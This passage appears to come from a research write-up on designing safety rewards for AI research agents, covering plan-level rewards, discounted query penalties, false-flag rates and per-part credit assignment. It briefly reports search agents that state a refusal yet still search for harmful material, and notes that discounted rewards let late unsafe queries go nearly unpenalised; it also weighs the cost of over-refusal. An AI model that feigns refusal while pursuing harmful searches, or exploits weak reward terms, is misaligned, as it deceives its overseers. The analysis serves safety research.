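| Queries | the request, the plan and earlier queries | searches that serve a safe purpose |
| Report text | the request and the complete report | useful text without harmful details, even in combination |

A reward based on a research agent's plan could stop harmful research before it starts. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related reward for models without search, which is higher the earlier the model's reasoning shows awareness of harm. For a research agent, the reward should depend on the plan itself and not just on whether the agent warns of harm, because search agents sometimes state a refusal and still search for harmful material.

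SafeSearch's query reward would need changes for long rollouts. It discounts each successive query by a factor of 0.9, so the fiftieth would count only 0.6% as much as the first. An unsafe query that late would barely lower the score, although the agent may look for the most specific details in its late queries. Even 50 unsafe queries together would lower the score by only 0.35 before scaling, about a third of the gap between a bare refusal and a reply that educates the user about safety.

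Penalising the worst query instead would ensure that late searches still count, but false flags would affect more rollouts as the number of queries grows. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless queries, about 6% of legitimate rollouts with three queries would contain at least one false flag (1 − 0.98³). With 50 queries, the share would be 64%. Judging the searches as a group would make more sense and could also catch queries that are harmful only in combination.

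The separate scores would help only if each one affected only the tokens of the part it rates. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a harmful request. The first has a safe plan and a safe report, the second has a harmful plan but a safe report, and the other two are harmful throughout. If a safe report earns 1 and the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, every token in the first two attempts gets +0.5, so the update makes the second attempt's harmful plan more likely. Scoring the plans separately gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The second attempt's plan then gets −0.25, while its report still gets +0.5.

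RUBAS scores several aspects of an agent's behaviour but combines them into one reward. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to assigning credit separately. A judge compares successful and failed rollouts to find a segment that may have decided the outcome, and only that segment can receive extra credit. The method rewards success at a task, so using it for safety would require a judge that can find the step where harmless research became harmful.

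If agents were rewarded for refusing at the planning stage, each over-refusal would also do more harm, because the user would lose the whole report. The training data would need to include legitimate research requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a public-health report on how people obtain prescription stimulants, and reward the agent for completing them.
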